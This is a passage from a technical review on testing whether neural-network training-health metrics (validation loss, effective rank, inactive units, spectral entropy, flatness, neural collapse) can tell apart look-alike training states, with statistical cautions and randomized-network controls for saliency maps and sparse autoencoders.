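Removing weight decay has less predictable effects. On addition modulo 10, Ootani found that 20% of networks generalized with no weight decay, 90% with a decay of 0.1, and none with a decay of 1.0. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses runs without weight decay as controls for grokking, whereas Prakash and Martin used them to produce a collapse after grokking. Researchers therefore can't infer a run's state from its weight decay setting and have to determine it from the run's accuracy history.

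A metric can also pick up traces of the method used to produce a state. One of Howe's signals seemed to precede generalization by 34,200 steps in a set of runs that included some with deliberately altered timing. Howe repeated the test on fresh runs and found that the signal had largely been detecting the alteration. Producing each state in at least two ways guards against this.

### Matching

Training accuracy, weight norm and number of steps can each separate two states without measuring generalization. Weight norm is a particularly strong baseline. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) compares several signals on 22 runs, using each signal's highest value in a run. Weight norm identified the runs that grokked with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.41 for the paper's own signal.

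The simplest way to match checkpoints is to save many and keep those with similar values. Differences between seeds make this easier. In one of Ootani's experiments, ten networks generalized after about 320 to 760 passes through the training data, so checkpoints from the middle of that range can include networks in both states after the same amount of training.

No early checkpoint matches the training length of a network that collapsed after ten million steps. The best available control is a network that still generalizes after the same number of steps. If the metric separates these two, training length cannot be the reason. The comparison with early networks is still necessary, but it cannot rule out training length by itself.

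Researchers can also control the weight norm during training. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, studied spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a layer's activity spreads over different directions. Spectral entropy normally falls before a network generalizes. When they prevented the fall by mixing the network's internal representations, the network took about 5,000 more steps to generalize. The mixing might have acted through the weight norm, so they repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights to match the norm of ordinary runs. The delay grew to about 8,300 steps, so the norm is unlikely to explain it.

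If networks collapse because some of their weights grow very large, matching on the norm removes the typical collapsed networks and keeps the unusual ones. A metric might fail on the unusual networks and still work well in practice, so researchers should report the comparison both with and without matching.

### Fixing the threshold

Wang and colleagues fixed an alarm rule in advance to avoid tailoring the threshold to the results. They track the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers on 100 training examples. They then fit a linear model to how these probabilities change over a short window and record the linear model's error, which tends to rise around the time a network starts to generalize. The alarm goes off when this error exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

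On new seeds, the signal had an AUROC of about 0.93. The alarm caught four of the five runs that grokked, but it also went off in six of the twelve that did not. On another set of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms and caught no runs that grokked. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee a good threshold. Wang and colleagues also left out runs that generalized early. Someone monitoring training would encounter such runs, so the results should include how often the alarm goes off in them.

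Twelve negative runs are too few to measure a low false-alarm rate. Howe chose thresholds that kept false alarms at or below 5% on the training runs. After a fit with only one negative run proved meaningless, Howe required at least five on each side of a split. In the main experiments, Howe's final rule gave no false alarms in 33 negative runs, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would do the same about 18% of the time if the runs were independent (0.95³³ ≈ 0.18). It takes 59 runs without a false alarm to bring that chance below 5%.

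Thresholds may not carry over to other tasks either. Truong and colleagues found that networks trained on modular arithmetic generalized after spectral entropy fell below about 0.61, but the threshold was 0.655 on a task about combining permutations. In another type of network, the entropy fell but the network never generalized. Setting a new threshold for each task requires labelled networks for that task, which somebody screening a downloaded model is unlikely to have.

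### Why one reading can fit two states

When a metric moves in one direction throughout training, as activation sparsity mostly did in the digit network, researchers can identify a stage only from the metric's level, which requires a calibrated cutoff. Suppose a metric rises steadily from 0 to 100. One network generalizes at 30 and collapses at 80, while another generalizes at 50 and collapses at 95. At a reading of 40, the first network is healthy but the second has yet to generalize, and at 85 the first has collapsed while the second is healthy. Such a metric can still be useful if the boundaries are similar across networks, but researchers have to show that they are.

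A metric that rises and then falls can give the same reading at two different stages of training. Howe found an example in the smallest model of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The metric was an induction score, which measures how strongly a model attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, a behavior that helps it continue repeated text. The score was close to zero after about one billion tokens of training, 0.93 at the next checkpoint Howe examined, and 0.36 after 67 billion tokens. It must also have passed 0.36 on the way up, so someone who saw only that number could not tell whether the model was still acquiring the ability or had partly lost it.

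The full trajectory resolves this ambiguity if it shows whether the metric has already peaked. It also makes it possible to set thresholds relative to a run's earlier values. For example, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* dates the onset of its signal to the first measurement that exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of the first three measurements. For a metric that rises throughout, the trajectory helps only if it has another recognizable feature, such as a change in the rate of increase at the boundary between stages.

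If only one checkpoint is released, users can't see how a metric changed during training. They could train the model further and track the metric, but without the original data and optimizer state, they would be measuring the effect of a new training run. A metric for released models therefore has to distinguish phases by its value alone or in combination with other metrics from the same checkpoint.

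### Scoring each pair of states

An invented example shows why each pair of states needs its own result. Suppose that researchers test a collapse alarm on 1,000 checkpoints.

| State | Checkpoints | Alarms | Alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Yet to generalize | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| Collapsed | 10 | 9 | 90% |

If the researchers compare only collapsed and healthy networks, the alarm looks useful. It catches 90% of the collapses, and its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 9 in 27, or 33%. If they also include the networks that have yet to generalize, the number of alarms rises to 99, of which 9 are correct, and precision falls to about 9%.

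The likelihood ratio from the first section depends on which networks the collapsed ones are compared with. It is 90% / 2% = 45 against healthy networks, so an alarm is strong evidence of collapse, but only 90% / 80% = 1.125 against networks that have yet to generalize, where an alarm is almost no evidence. Suppose a developer already knows that test accuracy is low and wants to decide whether to continue training. If 10 of 100 such networks have collapsed and the other 90 have yet to generalize, the alarm goes off for 9 of the collapsed networks and 72 of the others. An alarm therefore raises the chance of collapse from 10% to 9/81, or about 11%.

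Pooling the two kinds of negative case hides how poorly the alarm distinguishes positive cases from networks that have not yet generalized. If we treat the alarm as a two-valued score and count ties as half, its AUROC is 0.94 against healthy networks but 0.55 against those that have not yet generalized. The pooled AUROC is 0.90 because healthy networks make up ten elevenths of the negatives.

Precision also depends on how common each state is. Developers rarely release a model that has not yet generalized, so the 33% figure might be more accurate for someone screening released models, if collapses are as common among them as in the test. Alarm rates for each state let users calculate precision for their own mix of networks.

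### Counting runs instead of checkpoints

The example treats the checkpoints as independent. If all ten collapsed checkpoints came from one run, the alarm rate of 90% would describe a single collapse measured ten times. Checkpoints from the same run share their starting weights, their data and most of their history. The usual formula for the effective sample size makes the loss of information clear:

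n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of checkpoints, m is the number from each run, and ρ is the correlation between readings from the same run. With five runs, 20 checkpoints from each and a correlation of 0.9, the 100 checkpoints are equivalent to about 5.5 independent ones.

Prakash and Martin's accuracy figures for modular addition are averages over checkpoints within each stage, so the standard deviations beside them measure how much the network changed during a stage rather than how much networks differ from one another. It is safer to take one reading per run at a moment chosen in advance, such as the last checkpoint, and compare those readings. It is also safer to split the data by run, because if neighbouring checkpoints are on both sides of the split, the threshold is tested on checkpoints very similar to those used to set it.

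Runs can differ for trivial reasons, such as rounding. Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters on addition modulo 10, using 300 seeds, and changed only the number of processor threads from one to four. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which affects rounding. It changed whether the network generalized for 49 seeds, although the number that generalized rose only from 74 to 81. In Ootani's early runs, the success rate had seemed to fall from 95% to 55% when the number of threads changed, and to 45% on a graphics card. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared the same seeds under both conditions.

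Ootani recommends reporting rates over many seeds, but even with ten seeds the margin of error is 15 to 30 percentage points. Measuring more pairs does not make up for having few networks. For example, in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) compared 20 ordered pairs drawn from five networks, and their permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.0083.

### Coincidence and forecast

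A signal that appears at the same time as a collapse can help someone who has only the final weights, but a developer who wants to stop training in time needs a forecast, which is harder to establish. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, combined several training measurements into one summary and found that it drifted before training collapsed. They found this by looking back over a fixed window before each collapse, and they say it is not a forecast. They knew where to look because they knew when each collapse had happened, whereas an alarm that watched every run from the start would have many more chances to go off wrongly.

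To score a forecast, researchers set the alarm rule first, then read each run in order and record the first alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from that alarm to the event. It is only meaningful alongside a false-alarm rate, because an alarm that always goes off at step one would have the longest possible lead time.

Howe's main experiment shows why a correlation is not enough. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds and predicted when each would learn to continue repeated sequences, using two signals: the appearance of an attention head that attends to the previous token, which is a known step towards this ability, and training loss falling below a threshold. Both signals had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the order in which the runs learned the ability. But the attention head gave a median warning of 975 steps, compared with 50 for the loss. The loss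 mostly detected the change as it happened, even though Howe chose the best threshold in hindsight.

Only a look-alike exposed the weakness of using the attention head as an alarm. Howe designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful even without continuing repetitions, and trained ten networks that could not learn to continue them. The alarm went off in all ten networks. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring the network's outputs to show early signs of continuing repetitions at the same evaluation.

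### Cost and the use of small models

One objection is that this test is too expensive for the largest models. A laboratory that trains one very large model will not train ten more with different seeds, or keep one running until it fails. Public checkpoints don't solve the problem. Howe examined five versions of Pythia and found one run of each configuration, which is not enough to measure variation between seeds.

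Small models make the full procedure practical. A typical run of Ootani's network took about a minute on an ordinary processor, and Howe trained 118 small language models on one consumer graphics card. Such experiments can refute a general claim, since a cutoff described as universal should hold in small networks too. They can also expose software errors and show which baselines are hard to beat.

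Small models are less useful for setting thresholds or estimating how common collapses are in large models. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between warning and event more than doubled, so a change in training settings alone can invalidate a calibration. Ootani leaves open whether large models are as sensitive to rounding, because the effects of rounding may average out over many parameters. Failure in a small model doesn't always rule out a metric either. Random matrix theory is most accurate for large matrices, so a metric based on it may be noisier in a small network than in the models it was designed for.

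The states may also be less distinct at scale. Varma and colleagues note that a realistic model contains many mechanisms that develop at different speeds, while modular arithmetic involves a clear choice between memorizing and generalizing. A large model might have lost one ability while still acquiring another, so "collapsed" would describe the model only on a particular task. A reading from a layer that serves many tasks would be hard to attribute to any one of them.

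A partial test at large scale is still possible. Researchers could retrain copies of an existing model on datasets of different sizes for one task, find the size at which the copies stop generalizing, and check whether the metric distinguishes copies above that size from copies below it. This would cost far less than training new models from scratch. Howe also proposes a library of training runs that leave out the data required for a given ability. Laboratories could reuse these runs as negative controls for each new metric.

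## Which training-health metrics have been tested this way

No common training-health metric appears to have gone through all six steps of a phase-discrimination test. But researchers have compared several with at least one state that could refute the claim made for the metric, and most of those claims had to be narrowed as a result.

### Validation loss

Validation loss is the average error on examples held out of training:

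L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the network's output f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. Validation loss depends only on outputs, so it is not strictly an internal metric, but it is a natural baseline for internal metrics. Developers usually assume that training is going well as long as validation loss keeps falling.

Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, found a clear exception. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in an environment, on 872 recorded human attempts to land a spacecraft in the simple game LunarLander. A planner used the model to play the game. At each moment it tried 384 sequences of 25 actions inside the model, refined the best ones over several rounds, and carried out the first action of the winning sequence. Validation loss measures how well the model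 predicts recorded play, while the game score shows whether the model is good enough to plan with.

In one run, the average score peaked at 153 around epoch 310 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and collapsed after epoch 380, while validation loss kept improving. When Smolyanskiy and Shock trained eight models that differed only in their seeds, the score collapsed in five. Changing the cutoff would not help, because the score also ranked runs incorrectly. Among five runs, the one with the worst late validation loss had by far the best score.

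These runs are unusually good look-alikes because the healthy and collapsed models had the same data, settings and length of training. One seed collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that metrics computed on recorded play miss the problem because it develops over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions. They did not find the mechanism, and the planner's choices strayed no further from the recorded data in collapsing runs than in healthy ones.

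An earlier version of the same paper claimed that an internal metric, the reward observability fraction, could predict the collapse. This metric takes the direction in the model's internal state that most affects the predicted reward and measures how much of it the next 25 observations could reveal. In the one run the first version analysed, its rank correlation with the game score was −0.71. In other runs the correlation ranged from −0.55 to +0.79, and Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew the claim. They also set an alarm rule using 19 runs and applied it unchanged to 13 later ones, where it caught two collapses, missed seven and gave one false alarm.

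They then screened 108 candidate predictors, made from four summaries of each of 27 metrics, including validation loss. To correct for the number of candidates, they compared each correlation with the largest one that chance would produce among all 108, and none passed. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 in the original runs and about −0.1 in 12 new ones. However, the screen used only 17 runs, and a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.76 to 0.88 to pass, so the screen could have missed a moderately useful predictor.

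Validation loss can also be ambiguous in language models. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained models on text generated by their previous versions and tracked perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. In a run with GPT-2, validation perplexity was nearly the same after one generation (25.7) as after three (25.2). After the first reading it fell to a minimum of 23.0, but after the second it rose, reaching 208 by the tenth generation.

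Zhang proposes using the entropy of a model's predictions on a fixed set of examples as an early warning of collapse. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In five runs on a dataset of short stories, entropy fell below half its starting value a median of two generations before perplexity passed five times its minimum. That lead depends on using this very late threshold to define collapse. In the GPT-2 run, entropy first fell below half its starting value at the fourth generation, when perplexity had already more than doubled from its minimum.

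The GPT-2 results also include what amounts to a negative control, a second run in which Zhang mixed in 10% real text. Perplexity never rose above 34 in that run, but entropy still fell below half its starting value by the second generation, so the alarm would have gone off even though the run did not collapse.

Zhang also used internal signals to adjust the share of generated text during training on the short stories. This prevented collapse, with a final perplexity of 11.9. But a randomly shuffled version of the schedule reached a lower perplexity, 11.6, and a constant share with the same average reached 10.9. Zhang points out that nobody would know the right constant in advance. Even so, the experiment gives no evidence that the signals helped.

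### Effective rank of the activations

To measure the effective rank of a layer's activations, researchers record them for many inputs, put them in a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the strength of the activity in each direction. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, define the effective rank of a layer with D units as the smallest k for which

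(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_D) ≥ 0.99

The claim being examined was about offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act from a fixed record of earlier play. Kumar and colleagues had reported in 2020 that the effective rank of the last hidden layer often collapses during training, and that the agent's performance falls with it. If rank were a reliable sign of performance, developers could choose between agents without running them, which matters when a bad agent could do damage. Huh and colleagues had argued almost the opposite for image classification, that low rank leads to better performance.

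Gulcehre and colleagues first reproduced the positive correlation between rank and score on Atari games with one algorithm and a narrow range of settings. The correlation disappeared and almost reversed when they included more models and a wider range of settings. Some agents with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best agents from the narrow range, while others with a high rank played badly.

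Part of the explanation is that rank was low at two different stages. It fell abruptly at the very start of training, when the agent had learned only simple behaviour, then rose as the agent learned to play well. In some runs it later collapsed again, often to 1, and performance usually collapsed too. An agent with a low rank might therefore need more training or already have had too much.

Rank was similarly ambiguous across learning rates, which set the size of each training step. After a fixed number of steps, rank was low at the lowest learning rates because those agents were still in the first stage, and also low at the highest rates because those agents had reached the last stage. Gulcehre and colleagues could identify the stages from how rank changed over a run, but only when they carefully controlled the other settings.

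The link between rank and performance also depended on the type of unit. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, while a tanh unit outputs a value between −1 and 1. On the game Gravitar, ReLU agents with above-median rank outscored those below the median by about 1.15 points on a normalized scale, compared with about 0.19 for tanh agents. In a separate comparison, switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67, but higher rank did not reliably improve play. A rank cutoff set on ReLU networks would therefore be of little use for tanh networks.

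Effective rank has recently returned as a health metric for language models. After their initial training, developers usually put these models through several further stages, such as training on mathematics, code or refusals of unsafe requests. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, propose that these stages compress the model's activations and make it harder to teach the model anything new. They use a smoother definition of effective rank. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the activations and pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, then

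normalized effective rank = (1/d) exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

This is 1 when activity is spread evenly over all d directions. The future score in the table is the model's score on a new task after a small, fixed amount of further training. The results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model.

| Checkpoint | Effective rank | Score on current task | Future score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.74 | 54.2 | 71.0 |
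| General instructions | 0.71 | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 66.9 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 70.1 | 60.7 |
| Short return to general instructions | 0.64 | not given | 65.2 |

The first five rows are weak evidence, because rank and future score both fall at every stage, as would any two quantities that decline with training. The last row is more useful because rank and future score both rose even though the model had received the most training by then, so the amount of training cannot explain the whole pattern. However, the return to general data might have improved future learning directly and raised rank only as a side effect.

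Liu and colleagues describe controls that would address these problems. One compares each stage with general instruction training on the same number of tokens. Another adds no-op adapters, small modules that should not teach the model anything, to check that they do not produce the same signal. Neither the text nor the tables give results for these controls. The paper also describes a regression to test whether rank predicts future learning beyond what validation loss and the number of training tokens already explain, but its tables contain no estimates from it. The paper therefore proposes ways to test the metric but does not yet show that it passes.

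### Inactive units

A ReLU unit is inactive, or dead, if it outputs zero for every input in a large sample. With D units in a layer, the metric is

inactive share = (number of units that output zero for every input) / D

The fraction of dead units differs from activation sparsity, which also counts units that are off for only some inputs. It is closely tied to effective rank, because a layer with 70% of its units dead cannot use more than 30% of its possible directions. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the late collapse in rank to dead ReLU units.

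Researchers mostly use this metric to study plasticity, a network's ability to learn something new. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that as networks learned one task after another, the share of dead units rose, effective rank fell and performance on new tasks got worse. Methods that kept units from dying greatly reduced the loss of plasticity, which is better evidence for the metric than the correlation alone.

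In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether the metric holds across tasks. They measured plasticity directly by pausing training, copying the network and giving the copy 2,000 steps to fit random targets. The copy's final loss measures how easily the network can still change, independently of the metrics under test.

One study compared plasticity with inactive units, effective rank, weight norm and the rank of the weights in 128 agents trained on tasks built from two sets of images, with several kinds of reward. The correlations were weak, and each was positive on some task and negative on another. For example, larger weights were correlated with a loss of plasticity on photographs, but slightly correlated with the reverse on handwritten digits. Networks also often lost plasticity without having many saturated units, so a low count did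 not guarantee that a network was healthy.

Lyle and colleagues reject all four as explanations because they reason that a true cause should have a consistent correlation across tasks. This goes too far if plasticity loss has several causes, because dead units could do damage on one task while another cause dominates elsewhere and reverses the overall correlation. One of their own experiments shows such damage. When they repeatedly changed the labels of a set of images, a standard optimizer became unstable and killed most of the network's units, and the network could no longer learn a task that a newly initialized network could.

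Later work supports the idea that plasticity loss has several causes. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that no earlier explanation, including inactive units and rank, was sufficient in every setting it examined. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for separate mechanisms that can operate independently. It also warns that any two quantities that keep moving away from their starting values may look correlated. Even if inactive units are sometimes a cause, the change of sign is still a serious problem for using them as a metric, because users cannot interpret a reading without knowing which mechanism is at work in their network.

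### Spectral entropy

Spectral entropy uses the same eigenvalue shares pᵢ as the effective rank of Liu and colleagues:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log d

The two metrics are the same quantity on different scales, since the normalized effective rank equals d^(H − 1). Truong and colleagues measured H in the last hidden layer of small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. They claim that H must fall below 0.609 before a network generalizes. In a layer with 128 dimensions, this threshold corresponds to an effective rank of about 19.

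In their main experiment, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to 0.609 when the networks generalized, after an average of 14,360 steps. By their definition, the fall began before generalization in all ten seeds, an average of 1,020 steps earlier.

The mixing experiment in the previous section is their main evidence that the fall in entropy matters for generalization. At every step, they replaced each example's representation with a blend of 90% its own and 10% another's. With ten seeds, the resulting delay was only just significant (p = 0.044). The version that also matched the weight norm used 30 seeds and gave a much clearer result (p = 0.00005). The average delay excludes two of those 30 networks, which did not generalize within 50,000 steps, so it probably understates the effect.

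Mixing adds information about the wrong example to each representation, which could slow learning regardless of the entropy. The norm control does not rule out this simpler explanation. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that mixing may have side effects on training. A better control would disturb the representations by a similar amount without changing the entropy.

The claim that the fall in H is necessary for generalization also has a problem. According to a figure caption, mixing kept H above the threshold, but all ten networks in the first mixing experiment generalized anyway. If the caption is right, a network can generalize without crossing the threshold. If mixing only postponed the crossing, the fall may still be necessary, but the experiment shows only that the crossing and generalization were both delayed.

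The forecasts are less impressive than they appear. The distance of H from its threshold explained about half of the variation in the number of steps left before generalization, while the weight norm explained about 7%. The comparison left out the number of steps already completed, which is the most obvious baseline for predicting how many remain. Truong and colleagues also report an average error of 4.1% in the predicted time of generalization, but this is the error just before the event, when simply predicting that it was about to happen would be almost exactly right.

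The most informative test used a different type of network, a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention mechanism. It learned its training examples within 500 steps. Its spectral entropy H then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold, but test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task generalized after about 1,600 steps. Spectral entropy can therefore be low when a network has only memorized its training examples, at least in this type of network.

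No network in these runs generalized and then collapsed. The transformers trained for at most 50,000 steps, while Prakash and Martin's digit network took millions of steps to collapse. H kept falling slowly after generalization in all ten seeds, by about 0.04 on average. If it continued to fall through a collapse, a low H could indicate either a healthy network or a collapsed one. Truong and colleagues suggest that H might instead rise again, but nobody appears to have checked.

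### Sharpness and the large comparisons

Sharpness is how quickly the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. A simple measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The idea is that if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, the differences between training and test data should barely raise it too.

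Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of such measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image networks with systematically varied settings and examined over 40 measures. Some failed surprisingly badly, while others seemed promising. Measures based on flatness, the opposite of sharpness, often did better than those based on the weight norm.

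The following year, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average performance, because a measure with a good average can still be consistently wrong under some training conditions. They tested whether 24 measures derived from the earlier study rose and fell with generalization error under every set of conditions. All 24 failed, and each had at least one set of conditions in which it always changed in the opposite direction to the error. Many did much better when the requirement was relaxed. On one of the two image datasets, some were quite reliable in 90% of conditions. *Position* (2025) argued that many generalization measures remain fragile.

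Ordinary sharpness has a more basic flaw. In a ReLU network, researchers can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten. The network's outputs stay the same, but its sharpness can change a great deal. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, corrects for this by combining the curvature with the size of the weights:

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ · Tr(H_st)

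The sum runs over all pairs of rows w_s and w_t of a layer's weight matrix, ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is their inner product, and Tr(H_st) is the trace of the matching block of the Hessian. A low κ means a flat solution, despite the name. When rescaling shrinks the weights, the curvature grows by a matching amount, so κ stays the same.

### Separating flatness from neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in the training of classifiers. The activations of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the averages of different classes spread far apart. Despite its name, it is not a loss of generalization, and researchers have often treated it as a sign of good generalization. One measure of it is

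NCC = Σ (V_c + V_c′) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖²)

where the sum covers all pairs of different classes, μ_c is the average activation of class c, and V_c is the spread around it. A low value means tight, well-separated clusters.

Flatness and neural collapse usually develop together, so ordinary training runs cannot show which one matters for generalization. Han, Adilova and colleagues used grokking to separate them in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (NeurIPS 2025). They trained small transformers on modular arithmetic for a million steps, with three seeds. The neural collapse measure (NCC) was already falling while the networks were only memorizing. The relative flatness measure (κ) stayed high, which indicates a sharp solution, until about the time generalization began. At least in these runs, relative flatness therefore excluded the look-alike state before generalization, and neural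 collapse excluded it only partly. But the drop in κ coincided with generalization, so it gave no useful warning.

Next, Han and colleagues intervened on each property. They trained an image classifier with a reward for loose clusters, and NCC rose steadily while accuracy stayed the same. This is strong evidence that networks can generalize without neural collapse.

They then rewarded sharp solutions instead. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, validation accuracy ended at about 60%, compared with 78% for the best result. On a 100-class dataset it was about 38%, compared with 43%. When they removed the reward partway through training, κ on CIFAR-10 fell from about 2,210 to 1.9 and accuracy recovered.

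These results support a weaker claim than the one in the title. A network that classifies 60% of new images correctly, when guessing would give 10%, has clearly generalized to some extent. Flatness may be necessary for the best accuracy, but the experiment does not show that a network needs it to generalize at all. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from a conflict between the reward for sharpness and the ordinary training objective, because the reward works only while the network is uncertain about its answers. The recovery is hard to interpret too, since Han and colleagues added standard regularization when they removed the reward.

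Their theory requires both flatness and training examples that are representative of new data in the network's own features, so a flat network need not generalize. They also note that encouraging flatter solutions does not improve accuracy much. A low κ therefore does not show that a network is healthy, though a high κ might be a warning sign.

A short calculation suggests how easily a memorizing network could have a low κ. For the last layer of a classifier with two classes, the definition reduces to the average over training examples of

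‖φ‖² · ‖w₁ − w₂‖² · p(1 − p)

where φ is the vector of activations entering the layer and p is the probability of the correct class. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points in the scores before softmax, so that p(1 − p) is about 0.0066. Multiplying the last layer by four raises the squared weights by a factor of 16, but the lead grows to 20 points and p(1 − p) falls to about 0.000000002. κ therefore becomes about 200,000 times smaller, although every predicted class is the same as before.

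Anyone could run this test on a checkpoint saved before generalization. It also resembles what happens in practice, since Prieto and colleagues found that networks without weight decay tend to scale up their scores after fitting the training data. Han and colleagues used strong weight decay in their arithmetic runs, which may be why the memorizing networks kept a high κ. They did not test a network stalled by rounding error or one that had lost its ability to generalize.

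The table summarizes the most relevant test of each metric.

| Metric | Look-alike state tested | Result | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | World models that plan badly but predict recorded play well | Kept improving through the collapse | Whether a larger set of runs would reveal a moderate link |
| Effective rank | Game-playing agents before they learn complex play and after they fail | Low in both states | Matched-token and no-op controls in language models |
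| Inactive units | Networks that have lost plasticity, on several tasks | Correlation changed sign between tasks | Networks before generalization and after its loss |
| Spectral entropy | A perceptron that only memorized | Fell far below the threshold | Networks that have lost generalization |
| Relative flatness | Transformers before generalization | κ stayed high until generalization began | Overconfident memorizing networks and networks that have lost generalization |
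| Neural collapse | Transformers before generalization | Clustering began during memorization | Networks that have lost generalization |

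## Randomized networks as a null model for features and explanations

Training-health metrics reduce a network to a single number. Other tools give more detail about what a network has learned, such as which pixels an image classifier relies on or which concepts a language model represents. These descriptions are harder to check because researchers rarely know the correct description of a trained network.

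Researchers apply the same tool to a trained network and to a random network, which has the same architecture but untrained or scrambled weights, and compare the results. The random network has learned nothing, so it is a negative control for any claim about what training produced. If the tool's results are just as convincing for the random network, they are not evidence of learning.

### Saliency maps

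The best-known early version of this test is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class would change with a small change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation is a variant that produces cleaner maps by discarding negative values as it works backwards through the network's ReLU units.

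Some of these maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. A map that traces the outline of a bird seems reasonable even if it has nothing to do with how the classifier recognizes birds.

Adebayo and colleagues ran two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down. In the other, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. A saliency map that depends on what the network learned should change in both cases. Gradient maps did, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed, however many layers had random weights. They changed somewhat with shuffled labels but still highlighted most of the digit in an image.

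The result for the integrated gradients method depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. The bird was still visible after they randomized several blocks of layers, and the maps remained similar when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. When they included these signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately.

Later critics found that a method can fail this test for reasons unrelated to its quality. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct map highlights it. A random network's map may reasonably do the same, which makes a close match weak evidence against the method. They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only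 one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted both photographs for networks not trained on this task, but only the relevant one for the trained network. The evidence for this result is limited to example maps.

A method can also pass for bad reasons. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the similarity index that researchers often use to compare two maps, A and B. One of its factors is

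(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they look very different from each other and get an excellent score. A noisy method can therefore outrank a better one.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should sometimes stay similar after randomization. Randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and a part of the image that the lower layers ignore still cannot affect the output. In one image network, the class scores remained correlated with the originals after they randomized a layer, because the architecture has connections that bypass it. When they blurred parts of an image, guided backpropagation maps also predicted the effect on the classifier better than plain gradient maps did.

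Both groups of critics accept that an explanation should depend on the network it explains, but their results make the test less useful for ranking methods. It is still a warning sign if a map stays the same after the network's behaviour has completely changed, but a map that changes may be no more accurate than one that doesn't.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs, comparing quality scores instead of pictures. If a high score is evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned, SAEs trained on random networks should score lower.

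They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens of text. They did the same for four altered versions of each model. In the table, embeddings are the vectors that represent each token at the input.

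| Altered version | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn at random | Everything learned except the mean and variance of each weight matrix | The architecture and a fixed vector for each token |
| Weights redrawn, except the embeddings | What the layers learned, except the mean and variance of each weight matrix | The architecture and the learned token vectors |
| Weights at initialization | Everything learned, including the scale of the weights | The architecture and a fixed vector for each token |
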